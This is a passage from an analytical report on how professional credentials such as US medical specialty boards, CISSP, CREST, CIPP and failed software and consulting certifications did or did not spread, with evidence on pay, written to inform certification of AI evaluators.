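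In a little over two decades, doctors had built a respected credential without much outside help, but most doctors did not hold it. Only 20% of practising doctors were specialists of any kind in 1938, certified or not, according to Medical Economics' *A century of primary care transformation, chapter 2* (2023). Joel Howell, a historian at the University of Michigan, told the magazine that the founders meant to recognise outstanding physicians and never imagined that every doctor would be a specialist.

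#### The military and the veterans' hospitals

Howell dates the change to the Second World War. In his account, the armed forces gave board-certified doctors higher starting ranks and more pay, other doctors noticed, and many of them sought certification when they came home. American Medical News (2005) instead ties rank to residency, the hospital training that specialists undergo, rather than to certification. Doctors with at least two years of residency entered as Army captains or Navy lieutenants, while those without it entered one grade lower and usually stayed behind in rank throughout their service. Specialists did not always get the rank they expected, however. War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College, describes their resentment of career Army doctors who were promoted because they knew how the Army worked.

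*The shift to specialism in medicine*, a memoir by the official who planned hospital care for the returning wounded, points to two further causes. The Army needed specialists to treat several hundred thousand casualties, and the GI Bill paid for many discharged medical officers to train in a specialty. More doctors would probably have qualified for certification after the war even if certification had not led to a higher rank.

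The evidence is firmer for the Veterans' Administration, the federal agency that ran hospitals for former soldiers. A policy memorandum of 30 January 1946 required board certification for full-time heads of service and part-time attending doctors at hospitals that worked with medical schools. It exempted veterans who had passed the first part of the examination before military service interrupted them. The Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare's *Veterans' Administration Policies and Practices with Respect to Medical Care* (1951) reprints the memorandum in full.

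The agency adopted this rule so that it could offer residencies, which its new leaders hoped would attract good young doctors after its medical care had become a national scandal. The specialty boards decided which hospitals could train residents, and they expected a hospital's heads of service to meet their requirements, so a hospital that wanted trainees needed certified doctors to lead them. This gave the boards more power over employers than they would have had from running examinations alone. Congress was also preparing to pay specialists in the veterans' hospitals a 25% allowance, according to the Senate Committee on Finance's *Establishing a Department of Medicine and Surgery in the Veterans' Administration* (1945). The agency's chief medical director was to decide who counted as a specialist, so the allowance did not depend solely on holding a certificate.

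Specialists rose from 20% to 33% of doctors in practice between 1938 and 1949. Stevens attributes much of the growth that followed to federal money, which paid for medical research, new rural hospitals and training in veterans' hospitals. Certification stayed optional for most private doctors. In the mid-1960s they still saw it as a personal goal rather than something they needed to work, according to the American Society of Internal Medicine's *Use of Board Certification to Credential Internists* (1995). By then a large public employer had required the credential for nearly twenty years, but it had not become a de facto requirement elsewhere.

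#### Hospitals and insurers

The change came with managed care, in which an insurer limits patients to a network of approved doctors. Employers who bought such plans in the 1980s and 1990s wanted proof that the doctors were good. Measures of patients' results were new and hard to understand, so insurers pointed to certificates instead. The main body that accredited health plans also reported the percentage of certified doctors in each plan, so every uncertified doctor lowered a figure that the plan's customers could see. The medical director of one large insurer told a conference in 1994 that he had no objective evidence that certified doctors were better, but that his customers wanted them. (Later studies of patients' outcomes belong with the evidence on performance.)

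Survey results differ on how strict the insurers were. A federal commission found in 1994 that 57% of 108 plans required doctors to be certified or "board eligible", a term for those who had completed the training but had not yet passed the examination. The American Society of Internal Medicine surveyed more than 60 plans that year and found that only 10% made certification a minimum condition, though 74% strongly preferred it. Much of the gap may be because the commission's figure included plans that accepted board-eligible doctors. The society also lobbied for internists, many of whom had no certificate, so it had reason to present certification both as a growing threat and as a rule that plans could relax.

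The figures for hospitals conflict even more. The same society cites a 1992 survey in which 95% of hospitals required certification from new doctors who asked for privileges, meaning permission to treat patients there. A telephone survey discussed in *Use of Board Certification and Recertification in Hospital Privileging* found that a third of hospitals never required it of surgeons and subspecialists. Federal rules also forbid hospitals that take money from Medicare, the public insurance for older people, from using certification as the sole criterion for privileges. By the mid-1990s, many doctors who wanted insured patients needed certification in practice, but a doctor with a good local reputation could often find a way around it.

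By the society's count, two-thirds of American doctors held a board certificate in 1995 and about 200,000 did not. Stevens, who was a public member of the ABMS in the late 1990s, puts the proportion at about 90% in that period. Growth over a few years could hardly explain the difference, so the two figures probably describe different groups of doctors.

### The revolt against recertification

Doctors can keep a lifetime certificate with little effort, but medical knowledge changes. The internal medicine board offered voluntary recertification several times, but doctors showed little interest. In 1986 it voted to put a time limit on new certificates, and those issued from 1990 lasted ten years. Doctors who were already certified kept their certificates for life, as the theory of closure would predict.

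The board added more requirements in the 2000s under the name "maintenance of certification". In 2014 it doubled the number of points that doctors had to collect through approved activities, to 100 every five years, and announced that its website would publicly label those who fell short. Internists "went into open revolt" (Gilman, Miller and Goldstein, *Board Certification*, 2017), and nearly 23,000 doctors signed a petition against the changes. The board apologised, suspended some of the requirements, capped its fees until 2017 and began to accept ordinary medical courses. Meanwhile, a group of doctors had founded a rival, the National Board of Physicians and Surgeons, to offer another route to recertification.

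Fisher and Schloss, both practising heart specialists, argue against the scheme. The fee for general internists rose from $795 in 2000 to $1,940 in 2014. One study estimated that the average cost over ten years, including the doctor's time, was $23,607. About 13% of experienced doctors had failed the recertification examination on their first attempt. The board drew 98% of its revenue from doctors' fees and had transferred tens of millions of dollars to a foundation that bought a $2.3 million flat. Fisher and Schloss also found no credible evidence that the programme had improved patients' results. The board's finances explain why many doctors doubted its motives, but they don't settle whether doctors' knowledge should be checked again.

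In Lizzeri's model, a monopoly certifier profits from a lax test. Consistent with this, Fisher and Schloss report that in 2013 the pathology board offered recertification for $1,000 and nothing else. The internal medicine board instead demanded more. A certifier that collects a fee for each assessment may gain from adding assessments once doctors can't risk losing the credential. In an opinion quoted by the Credentialing Resource Center, American antitrust officials worried that a monopoly board might set stricter requirements than it needs to check competence, and so reduce the supply of specialists.

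How much doctors risked is less clear. Fisher and Schloss argue that the time limit turned a voluntary credential into a condition of keeping hospital privileges and insurance contracts. But in the telephone survey, 82% of hospitals let specialists keep their privileges after their certification expired. Some doctors therefore faced a real threat, but for others it was weaker than the protests suggested. In 2021, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of an antitrust suit against the internal medicine board. The next year, the board began offering short sets of questions throughout the year as an alternative to the exam taken every ten years.

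A lifetime certificate would be hard to defend in a field that changes as fast as AI evaluation. The internists' dispute suggests that a certification body should require renewal from the start, apply the requirement to its founders as well, and keep renewal cheap. Adding renewal is much harder after thousands of people have built careers on a certificate they were told was permanent.

### CISSP and the US Defense Department

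Information security specialists had no licence to build on. In 1989 a small group of them founded a consortium, now called ISC2, to create a common credential, according to ISC2's *Why CISSP Is the Gold Standard* (2024). The first examination for the credential, the Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP), came five years later. The CISSP had 46 holders at the end of 1994, its first year, as ISC2 recalled on its thirtieth anniversary.

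The examination is mostly multiple choice and now covers eight areas, including network security, software security and risk management. Candidates also need five years of relevant work, though a degree can replace one of them, and someone who holds an ISC2 credential has to endorse their application. People who pass without the experience have six years to gain it. The examination tests what candidates know, but the endorsement is the only check on how they do the job, and the endorser may know them only slightly.

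In 2004 ISC2 became the first certification body in information security to obtain accreditation under ISO/IEC 17024, for its CISSP. The US Department of Defense had decided that everyone who protected its computer systems, including contractors, should hold a recognised certification. Packt's *The need for CISSPs*, part of an examination guide, dates this policy to 2005, when the department published the manual implementing its Directive 8570. The manual sorted security jobs by type and level and listed acceptable certifications for each. The department wanted these certifications to be accredited under the same ISO standard, which the CISSP already was.

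The directive accepted other certifications besides the CISSP. For the most senior management jobs, for example, people could choose between the CISSP and certifications from two other bodies. But anyone who wanted such a job had to hold one of the listed certifications, and a company that bid for defence work needed staff who did. The department was thus like the large employer in the worked example of uptake, though nobody outside its systems needed a CISSP to work in security.

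Directive 8140 replaced the policy in 2015, and a 2023 manual replaced the old list. The newer rules describe several dozen work roles in detail. For most of them, staff can show basic knowledge through education, training or certification, so the CISSP still counts for many roles but is now one option among several. After nearly two decades of requiring certificates, the department now also requires staff in most roles to show on the job that they can do the work.

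The CISSP had 156,054 holders in July 2022 and more than 165,000 by March 2024. These counts come too long after the first one to show whether growth sped up after 2005, so they don't show how much of the credential's success was due to its founders and how much to the department. Where the holders lived gives some indication. In 2022 about 95,000 were in the United States and about 61,000 elsewhere, mostly beyond the reach of an American defence rule. Some foreign employers may have copied American ones, and multinational companies may have wanted one credential for all their offices, but demand must also have had other sources, including the rapid growth of computer crime and of the security workforce. The counts also don't show what share of that workforce holds the credential, or how many private employers refuse to hire without it.

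### CREST and the British government

Penetration testers try to break into a client's computer system with the tools and techniques an attacker would use, then report the weaknesses they find. Of the four occupations, theirs is the closest to AI evaluation, because in both fields, when a test finds no weaknesses, the client often can't tell whether the system is secure or the test was weak.

The British government had this problem as a buyer before CREST existed. It set up CHECK, a scheme that lets approved companies test the systems of public bodies and critical national infrastructure, as described in *CHECK penetration testing* by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. CHECK required the people who led and carried out the tests to prove their skill, so there was a market for examinations from the start.

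Testing companies founded CREST in 2006. It examines individuals and accredits firms. Counter Terror Business' *CREST* describes it as both a certification body and a trade association, two roles that the founders of the internal medicine board had deliberately kept apart. CREST's senior examinations include a practical test in which candidates attack a network built for the purpose and practitioners assess them. When CREST accredits a firm, it reviews policies and procedures and carries out on-site audits, according to an interview with its then president in Computer Weekly.

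CREST states that the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, reviews and approves every examination it uses to assess people for CHECK. Peers in the industry wrote and ran the test, and a technically expert buyer checked it. This partly addresses the conflict of interest that arises when a trade association certifies its members' staff. The arrangement depends on the buyer having specialists who can tell a good examination from a poor one. GCHQ has such specialists, but most hospitals and town councils do not.

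A second public body added to the demand in 2014, when the Bank of England launched CBEST. In CBEST, testers study the criminals or foreign states likely to attack a bank, then imitate their attacks on the bank's live systems. Because a clumsy test could disrupt payments, the Bank of England worked with CREST on standards for the firms and individuals who may do this work. The bank being tested hires and pays the testers, but must choose a firm that meets those standards. A regulator of frontier AI developers could copy this arrangement by letting developers pay for outside evaluations while it decides who is competent to do them.

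By its own count, CREST had just under 200 member companies about a decade after its foundation and now has more than 370. It puts the number of certified individuals in the thousands. For public-sector work under CHECK, the buyer formally required an approved examination, though CREST was never the only body that offered one. It is harder to say whether private clients came to insist on CREST, because membership figures show that firms found it useful to join but not whether their customers required it.

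The buyer then began requiring a different credential. On 7 November 2024, the CHECK scheme stopped listing approved examinations as the qualification for team leaders and members and required titles from the UK Cyber Security Council instead, according to the document history in the NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024). The Council is a government-backed professional body that started work in 2021 and holds a royal charter. It awards titles, up to chartered status, across the whole of cybersecurity.

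CREST's examinations still count after the change, but they have a smaller role. A team leader can use a pass in one as evidence of technical competence when applying for a title, and CREST advises that anyone who wants to lead tests in both of the scheme's technical disciplines must first pass an examination in each. The title also takes account of qualities that a technical examination doesn't test, such as ethics and communication. The episode supports Abbott's warning about jurisdiction, though in an unexpected way. CREST lost its place on the government's list to a body with a broader remit and official backing, although nobody had shown in eighteen years that its examinations were bad.

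### CIPP and the data protection officer

Privacy officers at American companies began to organise in 2000. Two rival associations merged in 2002 and took the name International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) in 2003. The IAPP launched its first credential, the Certified Information Privacy Professional (CIPP), in 2004. The CIPP is easier to obtain than the other three credentials, and candidates need no work experience or endorsement from a colleague. They choose a region, such as Europe or the United States, and sit a 90-question examination lasting two and a half hours, according to Termly's *9 Data Privacy Certifications and How to Get Them in 2025*. Practitioners help write the questions, which test knowledge of privacy law and practice.

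For roughly its first decade, the CIPP grew without any single buyer or regulator behind it. It grew partly because of new privacy laws and scandals over leaked data, and partly because many people had moved into privacy work from law, IT or human resources without a qualification in it. The association had 10,000 members by 2012, though members are not the same as certificate holders. The field therefore had an established association before the European Union created a new job in it.

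The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires public authorities to appoint a data protection officer. The same rule covers companies whose main business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. Article 37 requires the officer to have expert knowledge of data protection law and practice and to be able to carry out the role's tasks. It names no examination, degree or professional body, so thousands of organisations had to find an expert without a legal test of expertise.

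The IAPP advertises that a person who holds both the European version of the CIPP and its management credential will be "uniquely equipped" to be a data protection officer. Article 37 of the GDPR does not support the word "uniquely", since an organisation may appoint an experienced lawyer who has no certificate. The Spanish and French data protection authorities launched their own voluntary certification schemes for data protection officers, Spain's in 2017 and France's in 2018.

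The numbers rose as the regulation approached. A Grant Thornton note on the association reports more than 21,000 holders of IAPP's three credentials, and IAPP later announced its 25,000th certification. These figures cover all the association's credentials, and one person can hold several, so they overstate the number of people with CIPP. IAPP's *17 years, 30,000 members, and no end in sight* reports that membership had reached 30,000 after 17 years. One of its examples is a woman with no background in data protection who joined for training because her job now included it. GoCertify's *CIPP Certification from IAPP is Ahead of the Privacy Curve* credits the regulation with making privacy certification fashionable. This is a trade website's opinion, but it is consistent with the timing.

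When the IAPP issued its 25,000th certificate, its president argued that accreditation can establish a programme's quality but only the privacy profession can endorse it. The sequence of events suggests that the credential's spread also depended on a legal duty that left employers unsure whom to hire. AI safety managers are in a comparable position, since new laws give developers duties without specifying who is competent to carry them out. The IAPP now has an AI governance credential for this market too. The CIPP remains the weakest of the four cases as evidence of a de facto requirement. Employers like it, but the counts of holders don't show how many employers would turn away a good candidate who lacked it.

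### The four histories compared

| | Medical specialty boards | CISSP | CREST | CIPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | Specialists' societies, 1916 | Group of security practitioners, 1989 | Testing companies, 2006 | Privacy officers' association, credential from 2004 |
| Who judges candidates | Specialists in the same field | Examination, plus endorsement by a holder | Practitioners, with examinations the NCSC approves | Examination that practitioners help to write |
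| What candidates must show | Years of hospital training and a pass in an examination | Five years' work and broad knowledge | Practical skill in attacking systems | Knowledge of law and practice |
| Holders | 7 in 1916; two-thirds of US doctors in 1995, or about 90% a few years later | 46 in 1994; 156,054 in 2022; over 165,000 in 2024 | "Thousands" of people; member firms rose from under 200 to over 370 | Over 21,000 across three credentials shortly before the GDPR applied |
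| First clear outside demand | Veterans' Administration, 1946 | US Defense Department, 2005 | UK government, through CHECK | None by name; GDPR created the job in 2018 |
| De facto requirement | For many doctors in insurers' networks by the 1990s | One of a few options for senior defence jobs; unproven elsewhere | For CHECK work, alongside equivalent examinations, until 2024 | Preferred by some employers; no evidence of more |

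Practitioners agreed on a standard, ran an examination and attracted a respectable minority of their field without outside help. The boards spent thirty years at this stage, the CISSP about eleven and the CIPP about fourteen. CREST hardly had such a stage because its main buyer already existed when it began. When buyers and regulators became involved, they mostly adopted an existing examination, which was quicker than writing one. The Defense Department could list the CISSP in 2005 because ISC2 had started work in 1989.

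Outside demand for a credential could also weaken when the organisation requiring it changed its rules. The Defense Department widened its rules to admit other evidence of competence, and CHECK switched its requirement to a title awarded by a different body, though both still accept the older examinations as part of the proof. Doctors faced a more lasting demand because it came from many insurers and hospitals, none of which could end it alone.

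All four credentials were chosen because they succeeded, which seriously weakens these comparisons. Practitioners founded all four, but they may also have founded most of the credentials that failed. If practitioners founded 90 of every 100 new credentials and five of the 100 became industry-wide, all five could easily have practitioner founders even if that made no difference. The same applies to early accreditation, a broad examination or patience during the first decade. Outside demand is a more plausible cause because it preceded the fastest growth where dates are available, but some credentials may have had government backing and still failed to spread, as Malta's AI certification did.

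The four credentials may also have succeeded because the work itself grew. Medicine became more specialised, computer use spread and privacy laws multiplied, so each occupation would have expanded with or without a certificate. The histories also don't show that certified people did better work. A credential can become compulsory in practice even when the people who demand it have no evidence that it identifies the best practitioners, as the insurer's medical director admitted. Learning which features mattered requires studying credentials that had most of them and still stalled.

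## Credentials that did not become industry-wide

Software engineers and management consultants have also written down what a competent practitioner should know, set examinations and awarded titles, but few people in either field hold those titles. This may be because no buyer or regulator asked for the credentials, employers had better ways to judge people, the knowledge changed too fast for examinations to keep up, or rival credentials divided the candidates.

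### Software engineering

American states license Professional Engineers. Applicants normally need an accredited degree, four years of work and passes in two examinations, one on the fundamentals of engineering and one on a particular branch. In June 1998 Texas became the first state to add software engineering as a branch. Most software engineers could treat the new licence as voluntary, because nearly all states exempt people who work for a company or the federal government. John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who chaired a task force on licensing for the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), point out in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* that the exemption would cover virtually everyone who writes safety-critical software.

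Few people wanted a Texas software engineering licence. The state at first let engineers with at least 12 years' experience skip both examinations, yet its licensing board listed only 44 licensed software engineers in May 2002. Two professors at Rice University in Houston, who had been sceptical from the start, reviewed licensing after four years in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*. They found it "basically invisible" in the state's software industry, and no student had asked them about it.

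The ACM's council voted in May 1999 to oppose licensing as premature. It expected the public to take a licence as an assurance that the holder could produce reliable software, and thought the field knew too little to give that assurance. In 2000 the ACM stopped working with the IEEE Computer Society, the other main American computing society, on making software engineering a profession. It also left their joint project to document the field's body of knowledge, as Seidman recounts in *The Emergence of Software Engineering Professionalism*.

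Knight and Leveson gave more detailed objections. Researchers had tested few software engineering techniques scientifically, so experts would struggle to agree on what an examination should cover. Examiners typically took three years to update a licensing examination, and most states granted licences for life. Setting the pass mark would also be a problem, because employers short of programmers won't accept an examination that excludes many candidates, but they learn very little from one that nearly everyone can pass. Knight and Leveson thought most of these objections applied to voluntary certification as well, and noted that practitioners and employers had largely ignored earlier attempts at it.

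The IEEE Computer Society carried on without the ACM. It first offered a certification, the Certified Software Development Professional (CSDP), in 2002, and published an accompanying guide to the body of knowledge in 2004, which the international standards bodies later issued as a technical report. The CSDP was aimed at people with four years' experience. Its exam had 180 questions, lasted three and a half hours and was offered at test centres in many countries. If the lack of an agreed text had been the main obstacle, uptake should have improved after the guide was published, but according to Seidman the CSDP had just over 600 holders worldwide by 2008.

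The CSDP is no longer on the society's list of certifications. Two later ones, for associate and professional software developers, ended by February 2026. The IEEE Computer Society's *Software Professional Certifications* describes their replacement, which has two levels. After more than twenty years of trying to attract candidates, the society has made its requirements easier to meet. The upper-level examination again has 180 questions and lasts three and a half hours, but candidates can consult the guide during it and need no particular experience. The lower-level certification never expires.

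#### The Professional Engineer examination

In 2006, Texas stopped licensing software engineers on experience alone. For the next seven years, applicants had to take an examination in another branch of engineering. A consortium of engineering societies and the Texas board worked to create a software examination, and candidates could first take it in 2013. It drew 81 candidates in its first five annual sittings, according to NCEES, the national council that runs the licensing examinations. Another 19 registered for April 2018. By then, NCEES had decided to end the examination after the April 2019 sitting.

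Other small branches of engineering attracted more candidates. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018), an article from the national society of licensed engineers, lists 15 first-time candidates for the software exam in April 2017, compared with 37 for agricultural and biological engineering, 55 for naval architecture and marine engineering, and 317 for chemical engineering. NCEES reviews any exam that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates at two sittings in a row.

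One obstacle was the general examination that candidates had to pass first. It covered subjects such as thermodynamics and fluid mechanics, which many good programmers have never studied. IEEE-USA, a member of the consortium, named this as a barrier. But few people took the CSDP either, and it required no thermodynamics, so the general examination is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

#### Testing the explanations

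Weak demand from buyers and regulators is the explanation that best fits the evidence. An NCEES official told NSPE that it is hard to get people to take an examination if state boards aren't regulating the profession. Practitioners created both the CSDP and the CISSP, a security credential, as broad tests for experienced people, but the CSDP seems never to have had support from a buyer like the US Defense Department, which backed the CISSP.

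The same comparison is evidence that rapid change alone does not explain why a credential fails to spread. Attackers keep finding new methods, so security knowledge goes out of date at least as quickly as knowledge of how to organise a software project, yet the CISSP spread.

Employers probably had better information. The Rice professors argued that most independent developers sell their services to corporations, which can distinguish between "professionals and charlatans". An employer can also ask an applicant to write a short program and see whether it works. This explains employers' indifference to a basic examination better than their indifference to the CSDP, because a short program reveals little about whether someone can run a large project.

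The software examination competed with other credentials. Software companies certify people in the use of their own products, and such a certificate may be more useful to an employer that has already chosen a product. IEEE-USA advised software engineers who were ready for the general examination to take the existing licensing examination in computer engineering instead. Abbott's theory would predict this, since an older branch of engineering kept the work by covering software in its own examination. But there are no figures for how many candidates the alternatives drew away, and only 15 or 20 people a year were interested in the software examination to begin with.

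### Management consulting

The Institute of Management Consultants in Britain began with more support than any of the software schemes. It was founded in 1962, and Butler and Collins report in *The Failure of Consulting Professionalism?* that almost 60% of the country's consultants were members by the late 1960s. People could then join after six months of supervised work. The largest firms paid their employees' membership fees because they wanted to show that consulting could regulate itself without government regulation.

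In May 1980 the Institute made new members pass a written examination, partly to strengthen its case for a royal charter. Membership fell from 3,021 at the end of that year to 2,731 two years later. In 1983 the Institute replaced the examination with an interview, though *Organizational dominance and the rise of corporate professionalism* (Kirkpatrick, Muzio and colleagues, 2023) dates the examination's suspension to 1982. The examination may have put people off, but large firms did not come back after it was removed. In 1985 the ten biggest practices still had 1,600 staff outside the Institute.

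The Institute launched the Certified Management Consultant (CMC) title in 1993 and later let approved firms assess their own staff for it. By 2002 the Institute had about 4,000 members, only 7% of an estimated 57,000 British consultants. Its membership had grown since 1982, but the industry had grown much faster. Butler and Collins conclude that the CMC had little influence by then. In 2005 the Institute gave up its independence and joined a larger management body.

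The CMC is also available abroad. CMC-Global, which coordinates the national institutes, reports that more than 49 countries have one. American holders must pass an examination and renew the certification every three years, according to O*NET OnLine's *Certification* page for the CMC. Neither fact shows how many consultants hold the CMC or whether clients ask for it.

#### Why large firms relied on their own names

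The business historians Christopher McKenna and Matthias Kipping argue that successful firms could rely on their brands and famous clients for credibility and no longer needed an association to vouch for them. McKinsey is the clearest example. It helped to found an American association of consulting firms in the 1930s, when consultants were still struggling for respect, but refused to join the British trade association after opening there in 1959. A former head of its London office said that influential people had endorsed the firm largely because Shell and ICI had hired it. Kirkpatrick and colleagues, who include Kipping, quote a former president of the Institute who recalled that large firms came to regard being a Price Waterhouse or KPMG consultant as enough of a qualification.

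*Are Consultants Moving Towards Professionalization?* (Groß and Kieser, 2006) examines consultants in Germany and concludes that efforts to build a profession on the classical model would never succeed. Groß and Kieser nevertheless consider consultants highly professional if professionalism means how they behave at work. They also link prejudice against consultants to the difficulty of evaluating consulting services. A famous firm's name can reassure clients who face this difficulty, as Akerlof's account of brand names would suggest.

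Other scholars blame consulting's lack of a common body of knowledge. Many members of the Institute had trained as accountants or marketers and relied on those professions' institutes to certify their specialist skills. Butler and Collins accept this as part of the explanation but think the large firms' refusal to give up control mattered too.

According to the Institute's membership records, membership in the mid-1980s was slowly rising among small firms and consultants who worked alone, while large firms stayed away. This fits the explanation that large firms left because they had strong brands, since people without a well-known employer would still have had a reason to join. If fragmented knowledge were the main problem, consultants in small firms should have been as uninterested as those in large ones. However, small firms may also have joined because their staff had no in-house training.

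The early figure of 60% also shows that high participation doesn't always sustain itself the way it did in the worked example of uptake. British clients seem to have cared more about the firm's name than the individual's membership, so a consultant at a large firm lost nothing by leaving the Institute. The Institute's strength had depended on the support of a few employers.

No outside buyer replaced them. The government lost interest in regulating consultants after the firms promised to regulate themselves, and later tried to protect itself by getting better at buying their services. In 1992 officials told the Institute that it could not expect a royal charter soon.

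Competition between the Institute and the firms' trade association made matters worse. Kirkpatrick and colleagues describe a "race to the bottom" in which each relaxed its rules to attract large employers. The trade association's code had required consultants to give "independent" advice. In the late 1990s the association changed "independent" to "objective" so that it could admit firms with commercial ties to the software suppliers they recommended. An association of AI evaluators that needed the largest testing firms as members could face similar pressure to allow ties to developers.

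#### A later attempt with the firms' support

The trade association and the Chartered Management Institute have since launched a new title, Chartered Management Consultant. It had 2,262 full holders in February 2026, and more than 40 firms had committed to offering it to their staff, according to the organisers' own figures, reported in Consultancy.uk's *Take-up of ChMC accreditation grew further in 2025* (2026). The full holders would be only about 4% of the profession even at its 2002 size of 57,000 consultants. The growth suggests that uptake can recover when employers support a credential, as the theory of corporate professionalization predicts. It is too early to know whether clients will insist on the new title.

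### Chartered IT Professional status

In Britain, the BCS, the chartered institute for computing, awards the title of Chartered IT Professional. People can work in IT without it. *You need a license to touch that (revised 18 years on)*, a blog post from the software company Black Marble, reports no plan to require software engineers to hold a licence.

Employers can ignore the title, but they can also ignore the CIPP, so this alone does not make the title a failure. The proper test would compare the number of current holders with the number of experienced IT staff who could qualify. BCS membership would overstate the number of holders because many members are not chartered, and the whole IT workforce would overstate the number who could qualify because it includes trainees. The title therefore shows only that a royal charter does not by itself make a credential necessary for work, and it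 adds nothing else to the comparison of successes and failures below.

### Low uptake as a sign that nobody needed the credential

The software examination seems to have been carefully designed, so poor organisation probably does not explain its low uptake. *A Principles and Practices Exam Specification to Support Software Engineering Licensure* (2012) describes a survey of practitioners' work that the examination's designers used to decide what to test. Even a well-made examination can attract almost no candidates if they gain nothing by passing it.

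Perhaps these credentials did not spread because their fields did not need them. The Rice professors saw practically no effect from licensing in Texas, good or bad, and were pleased that universities remained free to improve their courses. Consulting became rich and influential without a common qualification. If employers can already identify good people, candidates spend time and money on an examination from which nobody learns anything new.

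The argument is stronger for employers than for everyone else. Consulting firms decided they didn't need the CMC, but the industry's growth doesn't show whether its advice was good, and clients might have benefited from an independent check. *Failed Professionalization and Management Consultancy’s Image Problem* (Muzio, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2024) tentatively suggests that weak professional bodies left clients more exposed to incompetence and misconduct.

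Knight and Leveson thought the public needed protection from software that could injure people, but that licensing individuals would do little to provide it. They wanted to consider regulation, pressure from insurers, and independent inspection of the software itself. Low uptake of a personal credential can therefore mean that a problem is real but needs a different remedy.

### Successes and failures compared

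| Credential | Outside demand | Rivals | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical specialty boards | Veterans' hospitals, then insurers and other hospitals | A rival for recertification only, from the 2010s | Most US doctors by 1995 |
| CISSP | US Defense Department | Other certifications on the same list | Over 165,000 holders in 2024 |
| CREST | UK government and Bank of England | Equivalent examinations | Thousands of people |
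| CIPP | EU law created a suitable job but did not require the credential | National schemes in Spain and France | Over 21,000 holders of IAPP credentials before the law applied |
| CSDP | None known | Software companies' product certificates | Just over 600 holders in 2008 |
| Software engineering licence examination | Very little, since the law exempted most employees | Computer engineering examination | 81 candidates in five sittings |
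| British consulting institute and its CMC title | Large firms at first, then very little | Accountancy and marketing qualifications | Almost 60% of consultants in the late 1960s, 7% in 2002 |

Rival credentials appear in every row, so their presence cannot explain the failures. Rapid change doesn't distinguish the two groups either, since security testing and privacy law both changed quickly. The CSDP shows that a written body of knowledge doesn't guarantee success.

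Outside demand best distinguishes the credentials that succeeded from those that did not. Each successful credential benefited from an organisation or law that put employers at a disadvantage if they hired people without proof of competence. This pressure had to affect the employers who controlled most of the work, but Texas exempted those employers when it offered a licence.

Employers' ability to judge people is a less reliable guide to whether a credential will spread. It seems to have weakened demand for credentials in software and consulting, but the British government required examinations for penetration testers even though GCHQ employs experts who could judge them. A government that buys penetration tests for hundreds of public bodies may prefer one rule to hundreds of separate judgments. The large consulting firms had reason to oppose a common title, because it would have made their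 staff look more like other firms' staff.

These conclusions rest on seven credentials, four that succeeded and three that failed. Two of the failures come from the same occupation, and the IEEE Computer Society was involved in both. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, so seven cases cannot show which condition mattered most or whether several had to occur together. The direction of causation is also uncertain, since the Defense Department may have chosen the CISSP partly because it was already doing well. All three failures were prominent enough for people to write about, and many others probably left no record.

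## What pay data, surveys and performance records show

The case histories do not show whether people with a credential earn more or do better work than people without one. For older occupations, researchers have studied this using pay surveys and patient records. Nearly all of this evidence is observational, meaning that researchers compared people who chose to get certified with people who did not. The two groups probably differed before certification.

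### Pay

Certified workers can earn more than uncertified ones even if certification has no effect on pay. Suppose that 100 able workers earn $60 an hour and 100 less able workers earn $40. Half of the first group and a tenth of the second get certified, and nobody's pay changes as a result. The 60 certificate holders then earn $56.67 on average, about 20% more than the $47.14 average for the 140 non-holders. This gap is due to selection bias, which researchers have to account for in every study of certification and pay.

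Researchers usually try to remove the bias by comparing workers of similar age, education and occupation. According to *Estimating the Returns to Professional Certifications and Licenses*, full-time American manufacturing workers with a certification or license had median earnings about $200 a week higher than those with neither. Differences in characteristics such as education and gender explained 62% of the gap. The rest could be due to the credential or to things that surveys don't record, such as ambition.

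People often cite the best-known early study in debates about voluntary credentials, but it provides little evidence about them. In *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market*, Kleiner and Krueger (2013) surveyed about 2,200 Americans by telephone. They found that licensed workers earned about 18% more, but found no clear premium for certification. They defined certification as a government credential and did not ask about credentials from private bodies, so their result doesn't apply to something like the CISSP.

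A larger government survey did record who had issued each credential. Gittleman, Klee and Kleiner (2018), in *Analyzing the Labor Market Outcomes of Occupational Licensing*, studied about 25,600 workers interviewed in late 2012. The 8% with a credential from a private organisation earned about 23% more than workers with no credential. The gap shrank to 10% after the researchers allowed for age, education, sex, union membership and similar factors. It was 7.5% when they compared people within the same detailed occupation and left out occupations in which everyone needs a licence. Factors other than the certificate therefore explained about two-thirds of the raw gap.

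The equivalent figure for licences was 4.8%, and the difference between the two was small enough to be due to chance. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that credentials raise pay mainly by keeping competitors out, because a voluntary certificate keeps nobody out. Gittleman and colleagues suggest that the signal may matter more than the restriction on supply. They are cautious because respondents often misreport their credentials. Of 138 people recorded as physicians or surgeons, all of whom should have had a licence, only 107 said they had any licence or certification.

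They also found that workers with a private certification that their job did not require earned 4% more than workers with no credential, while those whose job required it earned about 10% more. A credential for AI evaluators may therefore bring most of its pay benefit only once employers require it. However, the survey did not establish whether the law or the employer required the certification, and jobs that require certificates may pay more for other reasons.

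The study also compared credentials by their requirements, pooling certifications with licences. Credentials that involved courses were associated with 5.3% higher pay, and those that holders had to maintain through continuing education or periodic tests with 6.5% higher pay. Having to pass an examination or demonstrate skills made no detectable difference, but about 92% of credential holders had met this requirement. That left few people to compare them with, so the result doesn't show that employers ignore examinations.

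#### Separating certification from licensing

The Current Population Survey, the monthly US survey behind unemployment figures, has asked about credentials since 2015. In 2018, 2.3% of employed people had a certification but no government-issued credential, and 21.8% were licensed, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Certification was most common in computing, where it was held by 18% of information security analysts and 24% of computer network architects. Of all certified workers, 60% said their job required the credential, which suggests that voluntary certification becomes a job requirement fairly often.

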